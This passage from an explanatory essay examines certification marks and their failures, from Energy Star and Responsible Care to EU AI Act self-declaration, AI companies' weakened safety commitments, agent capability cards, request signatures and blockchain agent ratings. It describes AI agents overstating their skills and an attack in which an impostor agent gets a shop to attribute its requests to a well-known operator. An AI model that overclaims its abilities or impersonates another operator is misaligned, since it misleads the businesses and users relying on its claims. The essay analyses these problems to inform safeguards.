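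GAO tested only whether products could get the label. It did not examine later checks or estimate how many real labelled products fell short. Officials pointed out that some manufacturers tested their rivals' products and reported the bad ones. Complaints from competitors had led to a 2008 agreement between the Department of Energy and LG over how to test certain refrigerators, and the department later ordered LG to take the label off some of them. But the Environmental Protection Agency, which ran most of the programme, admitted that once products were in the shops, it tested only the high-volume ones. Officials also hoped that the threat of prosecution for false statements would deter cheats, but the warning appeared on only some forms and cited the wrong part of the US Code.

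The agency had already planned in December 2009 to have independent laboratories test products in most categories before certification. After the investigation, Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* reported that the programme was revamping its standards and certification processes.

### Responsible Care

Self-awarded marks can also attract real firms that adopt the rules on paper and do only part of the work. These firms are harder to detect than the people behind the petrol-powered clock, who never intended to comply. The best-known evidence concerns Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association launched in 1989. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people a few years earlier, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s.

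Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. Under the codes, firms had to work on reducing pollution, but not by any set amount. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to verify it. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of the study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

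King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members between 1987 and 1996. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. American factories must report their toxic chemical releases to the government, so King and Lenox did not have to rely on the firms' self-assessments under the programme. They weighted each chemical by its danger, counting a pound of arsenic as heavily as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions for each year from its size and branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

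Firms that polluted more than others in their industry were more likely to belong to the programme, even after allowing for their size and how well known they were. Anyone who took membership as a sign of low emissions would have been misled. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, but this result is less certain because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. With that method, only firms that joined or left during the period provide evidence about the programme's effect, and there were few of them. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The data therefore provide no evidence that the programme sped up its members' improvement, and only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

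The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but the pace picked up after 1990 mainly among firms outside the programme. The programme's defenders had reasonably expected firms to shame laggards in private meetings, pass on good methods and gradually come to care about the codes. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that membership drew attention away from members and towards everyone else. They contrast this with the American nuclear industry, whose own safety institute appears to have worked well, backed by a government regulator that could inspect a plant and order it to shut down. They suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by outsiders who can find out what each firm is doing, and note that the chemical association was moving towards outside verification.

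### The CE mark on AI systems

The CE mark is due to appear on many AI systems too, because the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires it on those it classes as high-risk. These include stand-alone systems for uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For nearly all of these stand-alone systems, the act prescribes "internal control", which involves no outside body. The provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the act's requirements, signs a declaration and applies the mark.

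Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces or emotions, are the exception. Their providers may use internal control only if they have fully applied official European standards or the common specifications that the European Commission has adopted in their place. Otherwise they need a notified body. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, reflects this division, with biometrics the only Annex III area on its list of the kinds of system for which a notified body can seek approval.

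The other group is AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. These products follow the assessment procedure set by those laws. If the law for a product lets manufacturers assess themselves when they have applied official standards, they can still do so, provided they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Adding an AI safety component does not by itself require an outside assessor.

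The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, also postponed the dates:

| High-risk AI system | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| AI in products covered by EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, whenever sold | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

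The European Union cited late standards and late preparations by national authorities as reasons for the delay. Late standards matter for self-declaration because a provider has more room to judge itself generously against vague requirements than against a detailed standard.

Providers also have some control over whether the rules for AI in products apply to them. Whether a component counts as a safety component depends partly on its intended purpose, which the provider determines. Lawmakers limited this freedom by also counting any component whose failure would endanger health and safety.

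A shopping agent is not in any of the listed areas, so the coffee shop will not find one with a CE mark that covers how it buys. An agent that ranks job applicants generally will carry the mark, and the company that sells the agent will have awarded the mark itself. The list for notified bodies includes a code for "Agentic AI", but the code matters only when an outside assessor is involved.

### How AI companies have kept their promises

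Providers under the AI Act at least have to meet rules that somebody else wrote. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the leading AI companies define safety in their own voluntary schemes, judge whether they meet that definition and interpret the results. These schemes don't award a mark, but like a mark they bring companies public credit. The companies get it for making promises, and they largely judge for themselves whether they have kept them.

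The most detailed measurement covers eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores 16 companies on each. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, gave enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, scored lowest, at 13%.

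The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and none got full marks. The average is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section, but the higher figure is impossible on an item with three indicators when eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.

The 53% score is better understood as the share of the promises for which an outsider could find evidence than as the share the companies kept. Wang and colleagues counted silence as failure, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about how it guards its models. Every company published what its models can do, which also serves as advertising, but only one indicated that it had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Some points were also very easy to earn. Companies that make no images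 or audio scored full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, and all 16 earned the point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores, partly because the commitments were vague.

Companies made a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 20 agreed to publish frameworks for managing the most severe risks. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight had not done so about a year and a half later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve existing frameworks and found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted the best practices found among its peers would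 have scored 54%, three times the median score.

The frameworks also change. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions and found that 75% of the material changes weakened or removed a commitment. Zhu also checked whether the companies' own accounts of the revisions identified each changed commitment and the direction of the change. For 64% of the changes, they did not. The figure falls to 30% if mentioning the commitment or its general class counts as disclosure, even without saying how it changed. On the stricter test, companies left 70% of weakened commitments unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

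A Claude model did the first round of coding, and its maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. Zhu reviewed about a third of the 710 entries individually, and no second person coded them independently. A weaker commitment may also be a sensible correction of an earlier mistake, and the study doesn't show whether a company did what its framework required at the time. But it does show how a self-awarded mark can lose its meaning without anyone lying, because a company can relax the rule, continue to meet it, and truthfully say so. A firm applying the CE mark can't do this, because it doesn't control the law.

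### Agents that advertise their own abilities

AI agents already declare their own skills to one another. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, a common format for communication between agents, each agent publishes a card listing those skills. Another agent can read the card and delegate a task. The card includes instructions for requesting the task but has no field for how often the agent gets it right.

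*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies Akerlof's reasoning to these cards. Suppose a planning agent needs a summary of who must compensate whom under a contract. It finds an agent that lists this skill and gets back a fluent summary that confuses the parties. No error message appears, so the mistake goes into the final document. Such mistakes accumulate when agents delegate to other agents. If three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, the final result is right only 61% of the time.

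Unreliable agents can list a skill for free too, so a provider that pays to make its agent more reliable earns nothing extra. In Mittal's model, no provider makes that investment, and reliability across the market falls to the level of the worst agents.

The proposed remedy is a "Trust Layer" on top of the existing protocols, with three parts:

- **Descriptors** replace the bare list of skills with a measured success rate, the test behind it, the model version and an expiry date. An agent might claim 91% on a named benchmark, valid for thirty days.
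- **Screening** lets a caller set a task whose answer it already knows, or rely on an outside examiner that publishes a signed record of its test so that others can repeat it.
- **Reputation** records how an agent's work turned out. A new model version cancels the old evidence.

Reliable and unreliable agents separate under the same condition as Spence's workers, with a test in place of the diploma. Mittal illustrates this with a simulation where agents succeed either 55% or 92% of the time. Without the layer, almost all investment in reliability disappears within a few rounds. When faking costs one and a half times what it gains, 58% of providers invest and callers get close to 92% reliability. The simulation uses no language models and builds in the theory's assumptions, so it shows only what follows from them, not how real agent markets behave.

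Mittal's argument about reputation also has a gap. It counts the income that an exposed agent loses as part of the cost of overclaiming. That loss deters a capable provider from cutting corners, but it does little to meet the stay-out condition, because a provider that cannot do the work loses only income it would never have earned honestly. To keep such a provider out, exposure must also take away something else, such as its other business or a deposit. Mittal suggests deposits that are forfeited after a confirmed failure, but only as an optional extra. Reputation is even less of a deterrent to a provider that can return under a new name, and Mittal acknowledges that the scheme depends on lasting identities.

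Many false claims on agent cards may be honest mistakes. A language model can describe itself confidently and be wrong, which Mittal regards as the typical failure. Penalties do little about mistakes the provider doesn't know it is making, but a test can catch them if the task has an answer that someone can check.

### When a firm's own word is enough

Self-declaration is cheap, which matters most to small firms, and it is fast. Energy Star listed the investigators' refrigerator within 24 hours, and would have listed an honest manufacturer's just as quickly. An operator that changes its agent's underlying model several times a year might otherwise have to keep running the old version each time while the new one waits for an examiner.

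Self-declaration can also deter cheats with much less testing, provided somebody does test. Suppose 10,000 agents carry a mark, and assume that an examination always exposes a false one. Outside certification takes 10,000 examinations. Under self-declaration, an authority can examine a random sample just large enough to make cheating unprofitable. With the costs used earlier, a cheat spends $5,000 on the fake and pays a $500,000 penalty if caught. When the mark is worth $61,000, examining 1,000 agents is enough, which saves nine tenths of the work. The saving shrinks as the mark becomes more valuable, because the authority must examine 2,800 agents when it is worth $200,000 and about 6,600 when it is worth $1 million.

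Neither Energy Star nor Responsible Care had this kind of sampling on a serious scale. Their records are therefore evidence against self-declaration with little checking, but they don't show how well self-declaration works when authorities test regularly and can impose a large penalty. The EU is building the means to do this for some AI systems. The Omnibus gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, powers to inspect companies and demand access to their systems. With some exceptions, the office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider.

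Sampling can be lighter still where customers notice faults themselves. The coffee-machine agent carries a mark for buying only what its user has approved. A user who finds an unexpected coffee machine on a card statement will complain within weeks, and if the complaints reach someone who can withdraw the mark, the operator's own declaration may be good enough for small purchases. But neither the user nor the shop can see whether the agent keeps a promise to delete the user's address and card details after the sale. A rival can buy a competitor's refrigerator and measure the electricity it uses, but it can't inspect that competitor's servers. Somebody with access to the operator's systems therefore has to check that the details are deleted before the mark can mean much.

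## Copied marks, sold marks and digital signatures

Inspecting the operator's servers protects the shop only from firms that apply for the mark, because anyone else can copy the symbol.

UL is an American company that tests electrical goods, and products that pass carry its initials in a circle. UL's *Counterfeit iPhone Adapters* (2016) describes how the company's Canadian engineers tested 400 fake iPhone chargers from eight countries, all carrying unauthorised UL marks. In the main test, the engineers applied a high voltage between the mains side and the phone side of each charger and measured how much current got across. Only three chargers passed. In a second test, twelve leaked enough current to risk killing the user.

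The 99% failure rate shows that a copied UL mark is no evidence of safety. It doesn't show how many UL marks in circulation are false, because UL chose chargers it already knew were counterfeit. Counterfeits often sold for as little as a dollar, against about $20 for a legitimate charger, and they sold in bulk. UL reports seizures of 29,000 from one distributor in Los Angeles and more than 90,000 from a single shipment in Mexico.

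The cost of faking compliance, f, is little more than the cost of printing the mark for a seller who copies it. Such a seller has no certificate for UL to withdraw, so UL has to rely on customs officers, police and the courts. The Los Angeles distributor faced criminal charges and a civil suit for its profits, but these penalties work only against sellers who can be found.

### Holograms, serial numbers and registers

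A certifier can make its symbol harder to copy by printing it with a hologram. This raises f, but only where buyers know what the real hologram looks like. A machine-readable mark has no equivalent of a hologram, because a copied file is identical to the original.

A serial number points to a record that the certifier controls. UL's newer marks include an identifier that buyers can look up in a public database, and some also have a QR code. A counterfeiter who invents a number risks exposure if any buyer searches for it. Copying the number of a genuine charger is safer for the counterfeiter, because the search finds a valid entry and the buyer will notice the fraud only if that entry describes a visibly different product.

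A register helps only if buyers search it. If 2% of buyers look up the number, a copied mark keeps about 98% of its value. Buyers often have little reason to search. Suppose 1% of the marks that the coffee shop sees are false, and each false one leads to a bad order costing $60. Looking up a mark then saves the shop 60 cents on average, so a two-minute search by a clerk earning $18 an hour only breaks even. As a register makes fakes rarer, it also weakens the reason to search it. Much of UL's advice to charger buyers doesn't involve its database. UL tells them to be suspicious of very low prices, chargers sold loose in bins, and misspellings such as "Abble".

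The shop's software could easily query a register on every order, which removes much of this problem. But a query would show only that some agent holds a certificate with that number. Any other agent could send the same number, so the shop still wouldn't know whether the agent placing the order is the one in the register.

### Signing each request

A digital signature can establish this. The operator generates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The agent's software uses the private key to calculate a signature specific to each message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, but can't use that key to sign anything new. Even an impostor who has seen thousands of signatures can't sign a new message, whereas a counterfeiter can print thousands of UL marks after seeing one.

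Visa and Mastercard already use signatures for the shopping agents they register. Web Bot Auth would let any agent sign its requests without enrolling with a payment network or with the websites it visits. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, took up the proposal as a working-group draft on 1 September 2026, according to the document history in IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the draft itself, set out the procedure:

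1. The operator publishes its public key at a web address it controls, normally a standard location on its own site.
2. Before contacting the shop, the agent signs a short text. The text includes the shop's domain name, the web address that leads to the operator's key, a fingerprint of the key, and the signature's creation and expiry times. The draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours.
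3. The agent sends its request together with the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the address for finding the key.
4. The shop fetches the public key, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the shop applies whatever policy it has for that operator's address, such as admitting the agent, limiting its requests or blocking it.

An impostor can name a well-known operator's address in step 3, but the shop will find no key there that fits the impostor's signature. This check can still fail if the shop's software saves keys without recording which address each came from. The impostor first visits under its own address, so that the shop saves its key, and then returns with the same key while naming the well-known operator's address. The software finds the key among those it has saved and attributes the request to the well-known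 operator. The real operator cannot detect this, because the shop never contacts the operator's site. The draft therefore requires software to look up each key together with its address.

A thief might also reuse a genuine signature. The minimum signature covers the shop's domain but not the contents of the request. Until the signature expires, anyone who intercepts a signed request to view a coffee machine could attach its signature to a different request, such as an order for forty. An agent can prevent this by also signing the page address and a digest of the contents. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated traffic only reads pages. A shop that takes orders has good reason to require it.

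With these precautions, a valid signature proves that the request came from someone who holds a key published at that address. It doesn't prove who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the user authorised the purchase, and Meunier and Major expressly exclude all three. An operator whose agents have behaved badly can also start again under a new address. The draft is meant for honest operators that want websites to recognise them.

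The shop also can't conclude anything from a missing signature, since most web requests don't have one. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) points out that an agent working inside a customer's own browser may be indistinguishable from the customer. Loosemore recommends checking signatures where they exist and limiting the action too, for example with a spending cap or a fresh request for the customer's confirmation. Those limits work even when the agent provides no evidence about itself.

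A certifier could use digital signatures to protect a conduct mark from copying. It would sign a statement that the agent using a particular public key met the rules on a particular date. A shop would check the certifier's signature on the statement and the agent's signature on the order. An outsider could copy the statement, but would have to steal the agent's private key to sign orders and use the mark.

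The operator, however, already has the key, so it could replace the certified model with a cheaper one, or let another firm use the key, and every signature would still be valid. Somebody would still have to check which software was signing the orders and how it behaved.

### The browser padlock

Even a mark that nobody can forge may mislead readers who take it to mean more than it does. For years, web browsers showed a padlock beside the address of any site that used HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol. The padlock meant that nobody between the browser and the site could read or alter what they sent each other. A fraudster's site could show the same padlock, even though encryption did not stop the fraudster from reading the passwords that users sent to it.

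Many people thought the padlock that browsers showed for HTTPS sites meant the site was trustworthy. In Google's 2021 research, only 11% of participants correctly understood it, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Google to remove HTTPS lock icon in Chrome 117*. HTTPS was once so rare that Internet Explorer alerted users when they had a secure connection, as Google recalled in a passage quoted by Chrome Unboxed. About 14% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS in 2013. By 2023, more than 95% of pages loaded in Chrome on Windows used it, according to Google figures reported by Bitdefender.

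Phishing sites, which imitate banks and other businesses to steal passwords, also adopted HTTPS. Nearly all of them used it and therefore displayed the padlock, according to a Google statement quoted in HKCERT's *Google will remove secure website indicators in Chrome 117*. The FBI and other organisations warned the public not to treat the padlock as a sign of safety. In May 2023, Google announced in Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* that it planned to replace the padlock in Chrome that September with an icon like the ones apps use for their settings. Chrome would continue to warn users about insecure connections. When almost every site meets a requirement, a warning on the few that don't is more useful than a mark on all the others.

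More inspections or heavier penalties could not have kept phishing sites from displaying the browser padlock, because the sites met its only requirement, an encrypted connection. They wanted the padlock because people took it as a sign of honesty, and they could set up encryption as easily as a bank could. A shop could likewise mistake an agent's valid signature for a sign that the agent is honest.

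### Twitter's blue check

Readers misunderstood the padlock even though its rule stayed the same, whereas Twitter changed the rule for its own mark, the blue check. The check originally showed users which of several accounts with the same name belonged to the real actor or journalist. After Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) in 2022, the company gave the check to everyone who paid for a subscription, as Scottish Legal News' *X fined €120 million for breaches of EU Digital Services Act* recounts. In *Renting credibility*, written for the European consumer organisation BEUC, Samyn and Rossetti (2026) point out that X changed the badge's meaning but not its appearance. Subscribers could therefore benefit from trust that the earlier identity checks had created.

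The subscription could not replace those checks, because an impostor pays the same price as the person being impersonated. The impostor may even be willing to pay more, since the real person's followers already know which account to read.

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its blue check suggested a verification that had not taken place. The fine was the first under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and also covered X's advertising archive and its treatment of researchers who wanted data. UKE's *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025) notes that the act doesn't require platforms to verify their users.

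According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), X argued that users generally knew what the check now meant and that Twitter's old verification policy also had shortcomings. The Commission still found the design deceptive. Its preliminary findings had also covered X's financial incentives and the extra prominence that X's algorithms gave to "verified" accounts. That prominence gave people a reason to buy the check even if they did not want to look verified.

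*EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (BSS, 2026) reports that X has since relabelled the accounts "premium" instead of "verified", and that it appealed against the fine in February 2026. In September the US Justice Department asked to support X's case at the EU's General Court, and the Commission said it would defend its decision (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). The fine came about three years after the takeover, and the courts may still annul it.

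Cryptography would not have prevented this, because X controlled the badge and could have attached a valid signature to every one it sold. The same could happen to an agent mark if its owner can relax the rules and keep the name and logo. A shop's software could guard against this by accepting only marks that name a specific version of the rules.

### Ratings from other agents

Signatures let a shop recognise an agent it has met before, and let others report their experience of the same agent. Enough reports might make a certifier unnecessary. ERC-8004 is a standard for collecting such reports on public blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operator can rate it. The standard went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) later counted 386,665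 registered identities and 527,270 ratings and other feedback records across 26 networks.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and feedback record on three of the busiest networks up to 13 May 2026. Most of the registered identities were placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file listing at least one service. The ratings were no more reassuring:

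| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Some reviewers might have used an agent without attaching the evidence, so Xiong and colleagues looked for signs that reviewers on Base had ever made the type of payment that agents there normally use. They found signs for only 6.2% of them.

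A high average score is also very easy to produce. Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, on a scale that ends at 100. The number of top ratings needed to lift the average to 90 is

n(90 − m) / 10

rounded up. An agent with three ratings averaging 87 needs only one. On all three networks, one was enough for the median rated agent, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

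That calculation assumes a limit of 100, which the registry doesn't enforce. Developers use the same field for star ratings, response times and revenue in dollars. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

The median agent on Base had received only $0.70 in payments, but that is 259 times the $0.0027 cost of a false rating, which is f in the stay-out condition. Because the registry imposes no penalty, a good score stops being reliable once it is worth more than about a quarter of a cent.

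The standard's designers warn that the plain average is easy to manipulate. They expect users instead to choose whose ratings to count, or to rely on outside services that judge the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist. They did not establish whether the manipulation had cost anyone money. *SoK* (2026), an October survey of such systems, still describes evidence of completed work as optional, so the main weakness remains.

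### Sybil attacks

In a **Sybil attack**, one party creates many identities and passes them off as independent. ERC-8004's ban on rating one's own agent applies only to the owner's and operator's registered addresses, so an owner can put a few cents in a new wallet and rate the agent from it.

Xiong and colleagues looked for such attacks by tracing who first sent money to each reviewer's wallet, and flagged reviewers whose funds came from a common source. A common source is circumstantial evidence, because strangers may get their first coins from the same exchange. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent repeating the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. One reviewer on Base left 1,181 feedback records for a single agent.

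Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to the standard, most of which would be weak on their own. Using the median rating instead of the average would stop one extreme value from deciding the score, but an attacker could still outvote 1,552 honest ratings with about as many false ones, for roughly $4 at Base's prices. Requiring proof of payment would exclude reviewers who have never paid anyone, but an owner could pay its own agent from a second wallet and keep the money. Counting all wallets with the same funder as one reviewer would make attacks harder until attackers learned to fund their wallets separately. A deposit that reviewers lose after a successful dispute could make lying expensive, if somebody can judge the disputes correctly.

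*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes limiting what false identities can gain. In this system, each link between two agents has a limit on how much one trusts the other. A payment goes through only if chains of these links connect the buyer to the seller and have enough unused capacity. Suppose honest agents have only two links to a fraudster, each with a $10 limit. The fraudster can create 10,000 more identities that trust one another with millions, but every payment to them from an honest buyer still has to cross one of the two $10 links, so honest buyers can have no more than $20 at risk in total. A good purchase frees the capacity it used, while a complaint uses it up permanently.

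A fraudster could also buy from honest sellers and complain falsely to use up the trust between them. The fraudster must first pay honest sellers and leave positive feedback, which provides a limited amount of capacity. False complaints use up that capacity too, and a cap on the length of each chain limits how much honest capacity is lost along with it. In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, losses stayed within the predicted limit.

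Most of the other remedies try to raise the cost of cheating, whereas AgentValve keeps V low for the cheat, so it is useful even when false identities are practically free. But authorising a common payment this way costs about $0.04 to $0.21, while the average agent payment that *The Web4 Agent Economy* measured on Base was $0.055. The charge would hardly matter to someone buying a coffee machine, but it could exceed the price of the small data requests that agents often pay for.

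The system also needs a starting point for trust. Zhang and colleagues assume an initial set of honest agents, called TrustRoots, which extend the first trust to others. A new seller can get a link from one of them by paying a fee. Somebody has to choose the TrustRoots and make sure they deserve the role.

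## Certifiers paid by the firms they certify

In most certification schemes, the firm that wants the mark chooses and pays the examiner. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no market for outside audits that worked differently. Shops want an AI agent's certificate to be accurate, but the operator paying for it mainly wants to get it. **Capture** occurs when a certifier grants marks that applicants don't deserve because the applicants make it worthwhile, whether through bribes, promises of other work, or repeat business.

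### The bribe and the future fees

The usual reply is that a certifier depends on its reputation. If it sells one false certificate and buyers find out, nobody will pay for its certificates again. Strausz worked out when the threat of losing this business is large enough to keep a certifier honest in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (2004).

In Strausz's model, a new producer arrives in each period with one product to sell. Product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a buyer who knew the quality would pay exactly that amount. The producer knows the quality from the start, but buyers learn it only after the sale. The model has four other quantities:

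- **p** is the certifier's fee, on the same scale as quality.
- **c** is what it costs the certifier to examine a product. (In the compliance condition earlier, c was a firm's cost of complying.)
- **λ** is the fraction of a bribe's value that reaches the certifier. It is 1 for plain cash and lower if the parties have to disguise the bribe, for example as a contract for other work.
- **δ** is the certifier's discount factor, meaning the value today of a dollar that it will earn one period from now.

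Suppose first that the certifier is honest. Producers with quality above 2p pay the fee, p, and sell at a price equal to their true quality, while the rest sell without a certificate. Uncertified products then range in quality from 0 to 2p, so buyers pay the average, p, for any of them. A producer with quality of exactly 2p earns p either way, because a certified sale brings in 2p minus the fee. The certifier therefore has a customer in a share 1 − 2p of all periods and makes p − c from each.

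Now suppose the certifier offers, before examining anything, to certify a product at the top quality of 1 in return for a bribe. A producer with a bad product can sell it for p without a certificate or for 1 with a false one, so it will pay up to 1 − p. Buyers discover the lie once they have the product, and the certifier never gets another customer. It does better to stay honest if

δ(1 − 2p)(p − c) / (1 − δ) ≥ λ(1 − p)

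The left-hand side is today's value of all the certifier's future profits, and the right-hand side is the largest bribe on offer. Solving for δ gives the critical discount factor:

δ ≥ λ(1 − p) / [λ(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)(p − c)]

In the simplest case, examinations cost nothing (c = 0) and the certifier gets the full value of a bribe (λ = 1). A monopolist that ignored the risk of capture would then charge 0.25, because that fee brings in the most money. The table compares this fee with the one that makes honesty easiest and with a fee that competition has driven down to 0.05.

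| Fee | Largest bribe | Average income per period | Periods of income the bribe is worth | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 21 | 0.955 |
| 0.25 (monopoly fee) | 0.75 | 0.125 | 6 | 0.857 |
| 0.293 (best fee for honesty) | 0.707 | 0.121 | 5.8 | 0.854 |

These thresholds are easy to meet when customers arrive often, because a period is the time between one potential customer and the next. A certifier that meets one potential customer a week and discounts the future by 10% a year has a discount factor of about 0.998, which is enough even at the lowest fee in the table. The thresholds are harder to meet for a certifier that expects few customers or may not survive. If a new certifier of AI agents thinks it has a one-in-five chance of closing before the next applicant arrives, its discount factor is at most 0.8, and no fee in the model would keep it honest.

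### Why high fees and few certifiers help

A low fee makes honesty harder because the certifier has less future income to lose and bad producers will pay more for a false certificate. At a fee of 0.05, every product with a quality above 0.1 gets certified, so buyers assume anything uncertified is nearly worthless. A false certificate can then gain a bad producer almost the full price of a perfect product.

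This second effect explains why the best fee for honesty is above the monopoly fee. The certifier's income peaks at a fee of 0.25, so raising the fee slightly above that hardly changes its income but reduces the largest bribe.

Sharing the market has a similar effect to cutting the fee. If two certifiers split the customers equally at a fee of 0.25, each has half as much future income at stake, while the bribe stays the same size. The discount factor they need to stay honest rises from 0.857 to 0.923, or to 0.968 with five certifiers. At a discount factor of 0.9, a single certifier could stay honest at any fee between about 0.13 and 0.42, but no fee would keep two certifiers honest if they split the customers equally. Strausz concludes that price competition tends to leave one certifier with the whole market, charging the lowest fee at which buyers can still trust it.

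By the same reasoning, firms have a motive to hire a certifier instead of vouching for themselves. A firm that lies about its product risks only its future sales, while a certifier that lies risks its income from every client. With c = 0 and λ = 1, a certifier that serves three or more producers in turn can stay honest with a lower discount factor than a producer would need for its own claims to be believed.

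However, high fees exclude honest firms. In the model, 90% of producers buy a certificate at a fee of 0.05, but only 41% do at 0.293. A small operator with a careful agent might reasonably object to paying more so that its certifier has less reason to take bribes from other firms.

### When false certificates stay hidden

Buyers in Strausz's model always discover a false certificate after the sale. This sometimes happens in practice. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen certified false accounts for the energy company Enron, and when the scandal broke, Andersen lost all public credibility and collapsed. Strausz also notes that documented cases of capture are relatively rare. But undiscovered cases don't get documented, so the rarity of documented cases is weak evidence that certifiers are honest.

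When a customer disputes an order, the coffee shop would often be unable to tell whether the agent broke its rules or the customer forgot approving the purchase.

The expected loss of future profits from taking a bribe is proportional to the chance of exposure. Suppose a certifier makes a profit of $5,000 on each of 100 certificates a year and values a dollar earned next year at 90 cents today. Its future profits are then worth $4.5 million. If an undeserved mark is worth $200,000 to an operator who offers all of that as a bribe, the certifier should refuse as long as the chance of exposure is above about 4%. If the mark is worth $1 million and the operator again offers its full value, the chance has to be above about 22%.

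The example assumes that the certifier's profit per certificate stays at $5,000 while V, the value of the mark, rises. Strausz measures fees and bribes on the same scale as the product's value, so in the model they can grow together. In a real market, an operator that doesn't deserve the mark will pay more for it as V rises, but competition may hold honest fees close to the cost of an examination. If so, certifiers become easier to corrupt as the mark becomes more valuable. This is an inference from the model, not one of Strausz's results.

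Slow discovery also makes bribery more profitable. In Strausz's model, the certifier meets one producer at a time and faces exposure before the next one arrives, so it can collect only one bribe. If false certificates took a year to come to light, the certifier in the example could sell 25 of them at $200,000 each. The $5 million it collected would be more than all its future profits are worth, so even certain exposure would not deter it.

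### Choosing the most lenient examiner

A certifier also needs applicants to keep choosing it. If buyers can't recognise false certificates, a strict certifier gains nothing from buyers and may lose applicants to a more lenient rival.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) looked for this effect in 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 licensed private facilities in New York State between 2007 and 2010. Most were garages, and drivers could choose any that served the public. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete on price. They made their money from repairs and servicing, which gave them a reason to keep drivers happy. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

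Bennett and colleagues found that each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by just under 0.1 percentage points, after allowing for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Only 7% of cars failed, so each extra competitor turned roughly one in every hundred fails into a pass.

Two comparisons make cheating the most likely explanation, although garages in crowded areas might differ in other ways, since competitors were not assigned at random. The first is with facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a city government's or a power company's. These facilities had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of facilities nearby.

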